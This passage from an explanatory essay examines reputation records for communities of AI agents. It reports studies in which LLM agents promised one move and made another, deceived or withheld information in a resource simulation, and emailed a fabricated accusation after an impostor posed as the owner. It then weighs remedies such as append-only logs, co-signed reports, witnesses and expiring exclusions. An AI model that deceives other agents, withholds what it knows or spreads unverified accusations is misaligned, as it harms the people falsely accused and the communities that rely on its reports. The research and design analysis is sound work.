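A broken announcement isn't always hostile. In the dinner game, groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off. GPT-5.2 and Claude agents in mixed groups began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but within a few rounds they were announcing the expensive dish honestly. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although none of them had become more cooperative. As in the game of Bhandary and colleagues, the agents were keeping track of honesty rather than restraint.

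An agent that trusted the others' promises could also score far lower than they did. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round when it announced first, compared with 2.62 for each of the others. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others promised to, but they ordered the expensive one anyway.

These were promises about an agent's own next move, while gossip is about what somebody else did. The motives differ, so the rates can't be applied to gossip. But the variation between games suggests that a community couldn't trust a model's reports in every setting because it had passed one test of honesty.

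In a later study, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked whether their earlier method had itself encouraged planned lies. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation where agents could talk freely or stay silent, and the prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. The study covers 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

| Agents' goals | Share of messages that were deceptive |
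|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.7% |
| Competitive | 21.7% |
| Mixed | 19.3% |

Competitive agents look more honest than aligned ones here, partly because they talked less and hoarded resources. In 61 to 93 per cent of the rounds in which agents had planned to deceive, they withheld information rather than send a deceptive message. Fabrication increased two- to sevenfold from the early rounds to the late rounds, as resources ran down.

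Silence may be a bigger problem than lying for a record built from gossip. Other agents can check a false statement against the logs, but they may never learn that a witness had something to report. Human markets have the same problem. Pei cites research by Nosko and Tadelis, who found that only 0.07 per cent of reviews on eBay were negative, although a far larger share of buyers said in a survey that they were dissatisfied. Sellers had bribed or harassed some of those who complained.

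An invented example shows how missing reports can bring back the fear of being attacked. Suppose 40 per cent of agents are raiders that attack in one encounter out of five, and the rest never attack first. A stranger then has an 8 per cent chance of attacking. If victims report every attack, a stranger with no complaints after ten encounters has a 1.3 per cent chance of attacking in the next one. If victims report one attack in ten, the chance is still 7.1 per cent. That is above the 6.25 per cent at which striking first became the better choice in the first example of the one-shot game, so an agent would still do better by attacking a stranger with no complaints.

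False accusations can damage the reputations of the innocent, and agents can spread them quickly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone posing as an agent's owner gave it a made-up story about a named person, and the agent emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list. If recipients pass such a story on, a later reader may mistake the copies for independent reports.

### Four ways to protect a record

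What follows is an argument from how each remedy works, not a set of experimental results.

An append-only log lets its keeper add entries but not change or remove them. Each new entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone alters an old entry, the code after it no longer matches. Such a log addresses the erasure in Pei's model, as long as every encounter produces an entry, but it doesn't prevent entries that are false from the start. The keeper could also show different logs to different agents, so some outsiders need to hold copies and compare them.

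Under a second approach, both parties sign each report. Neither can then forge the other's agreement, but an attacker can refuse to sign. To get round this, the agents could sign a numbered opening entry before either gains access to the other, and a closing entry afterwards. A missing closing entry leaves a visible gap, which defeats erasure by showing that something went wrong, but it doesn't show who was at fault. A spiteful agent could refuse to close a peaceful encounter to put its partner under suspicion.

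Independent witnesses can help with that. If each of three witnesses is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. As with the detectors in the attribution example, this holds only if their errors are unrelated. Witnesses may also keep quiet if they depend on the attacker for trade.

Penalties for false accusation are the hardest to set. If a false accuser gains 2 and the community exposes half of such lies, the penalty must exceed 4 to deter lying. But if honest victims fail to prove their case three times in ten, and the community treats every failure as a lie, each honest report carries an expected loss of more than 1.2. Many victims will then prefer to say nothing. In the investment experiment described earlier, even a small fee halved the marking of known cheats. The community should therefore punish only accusations it can show were invented,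 not those that are merely unproven.

| Remedy | Who must be trusted | If the victim can't report |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Whoever writes the entries, and outsiders who keep copies | Works if the host records attacks automatically |
| Reports signed by both parties | Nobody for the signatures, but someone must judge unfinished encounters | The missing closing entry raises an alarm without settling blame |
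| Independent witnesses | A majority of them, and whoever chooses them | Works if they saw the attack themselves |
| Penalties for false accusation | Whoever decides which accusations are false | No help, and may discourage the victim's operator from reporting |

The best combination is probably a log that the host writes automatically, with numbered entries and copies held by several operators. The record then doesn't depend on a report from the victim, which may have been deleted. If both agents also sign an entry when an encounter opens, the host can't quietly leave that encounter out. But a host that belongs to one of the rivals can still misdescribe what happened between the opening and closing entries, and only witnesses outside its control could contradict it.

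### Letting a bad record expire

If nobody can erase a record and bad marks never expire, the earlier problem of offenders with nothing left to lose returns. Innocent agents can end up in the same position. Suppose one peaceful encounter in a hundred wrongly produces a mark. If marks last forever, only 37 per cent of peaceful agents still have a clean record after 100 encounters. If each mark instead leads to seven periods of exclusion, with one encounter per period, about 6.5 per cent of peaceful agents are excluded at any time.

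Temporary exclusion can still deter a first strike. For example, a peaceful agent might get 1 per period and an excluded one 0.3, with a discount factor δ of 0.9. Seven periods of exclusion, starting in the period after the attack, would then reduce the attacker's payoff by 3.29 in present value. That is enough to deter a strike that gains 3, but six periods would not be enough, since they reduce the payoff by only 2.95.

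Deterring a second attack is harder, and how much harder depends largely on the rule for extending the exclusion. The table shows the extra loss from attacking again.

| Rule | Attack in the first period of exclusion | Attack in the last period of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion is already permanent | 0 | never ends |
| The seven periods start again | 0.33 | 3.29 |
| Seven more periods are added | 1.75 | 3.29 |

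Restarting the count is almost no threat to an agent that has just been excluded, because it adds only one period to the end of the exclusion. Adding seven more periods works much better. But neither rule deters a new strike worth 3 at the start of the exclusion, so the host would need to suspend the agent's power to harm others for at least the early part.

The community also has to decide which periods count toward an agent's exclusion. An operator could switch the excluded agent off for seven periods and do business through another one. A safer rule would count only periods in which the agent is running and dealing peacefully with the few partners that still accept it, and would exclude every agent the operator runs.

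The host can let entries expire without destroying evidence by keeping the full log for investigators and calculating an agent's current standing only from recent entries. Good entries should also lose weight with age, or an agent could build up a good record and then rely on it after its behaviour worsens. The host can't control private memory, so an agent whose own notes still describe a neighbour as dangerous may keep refusing to deal with it, or strike it out of fear, long after the neighbour's shared standing has recovered.
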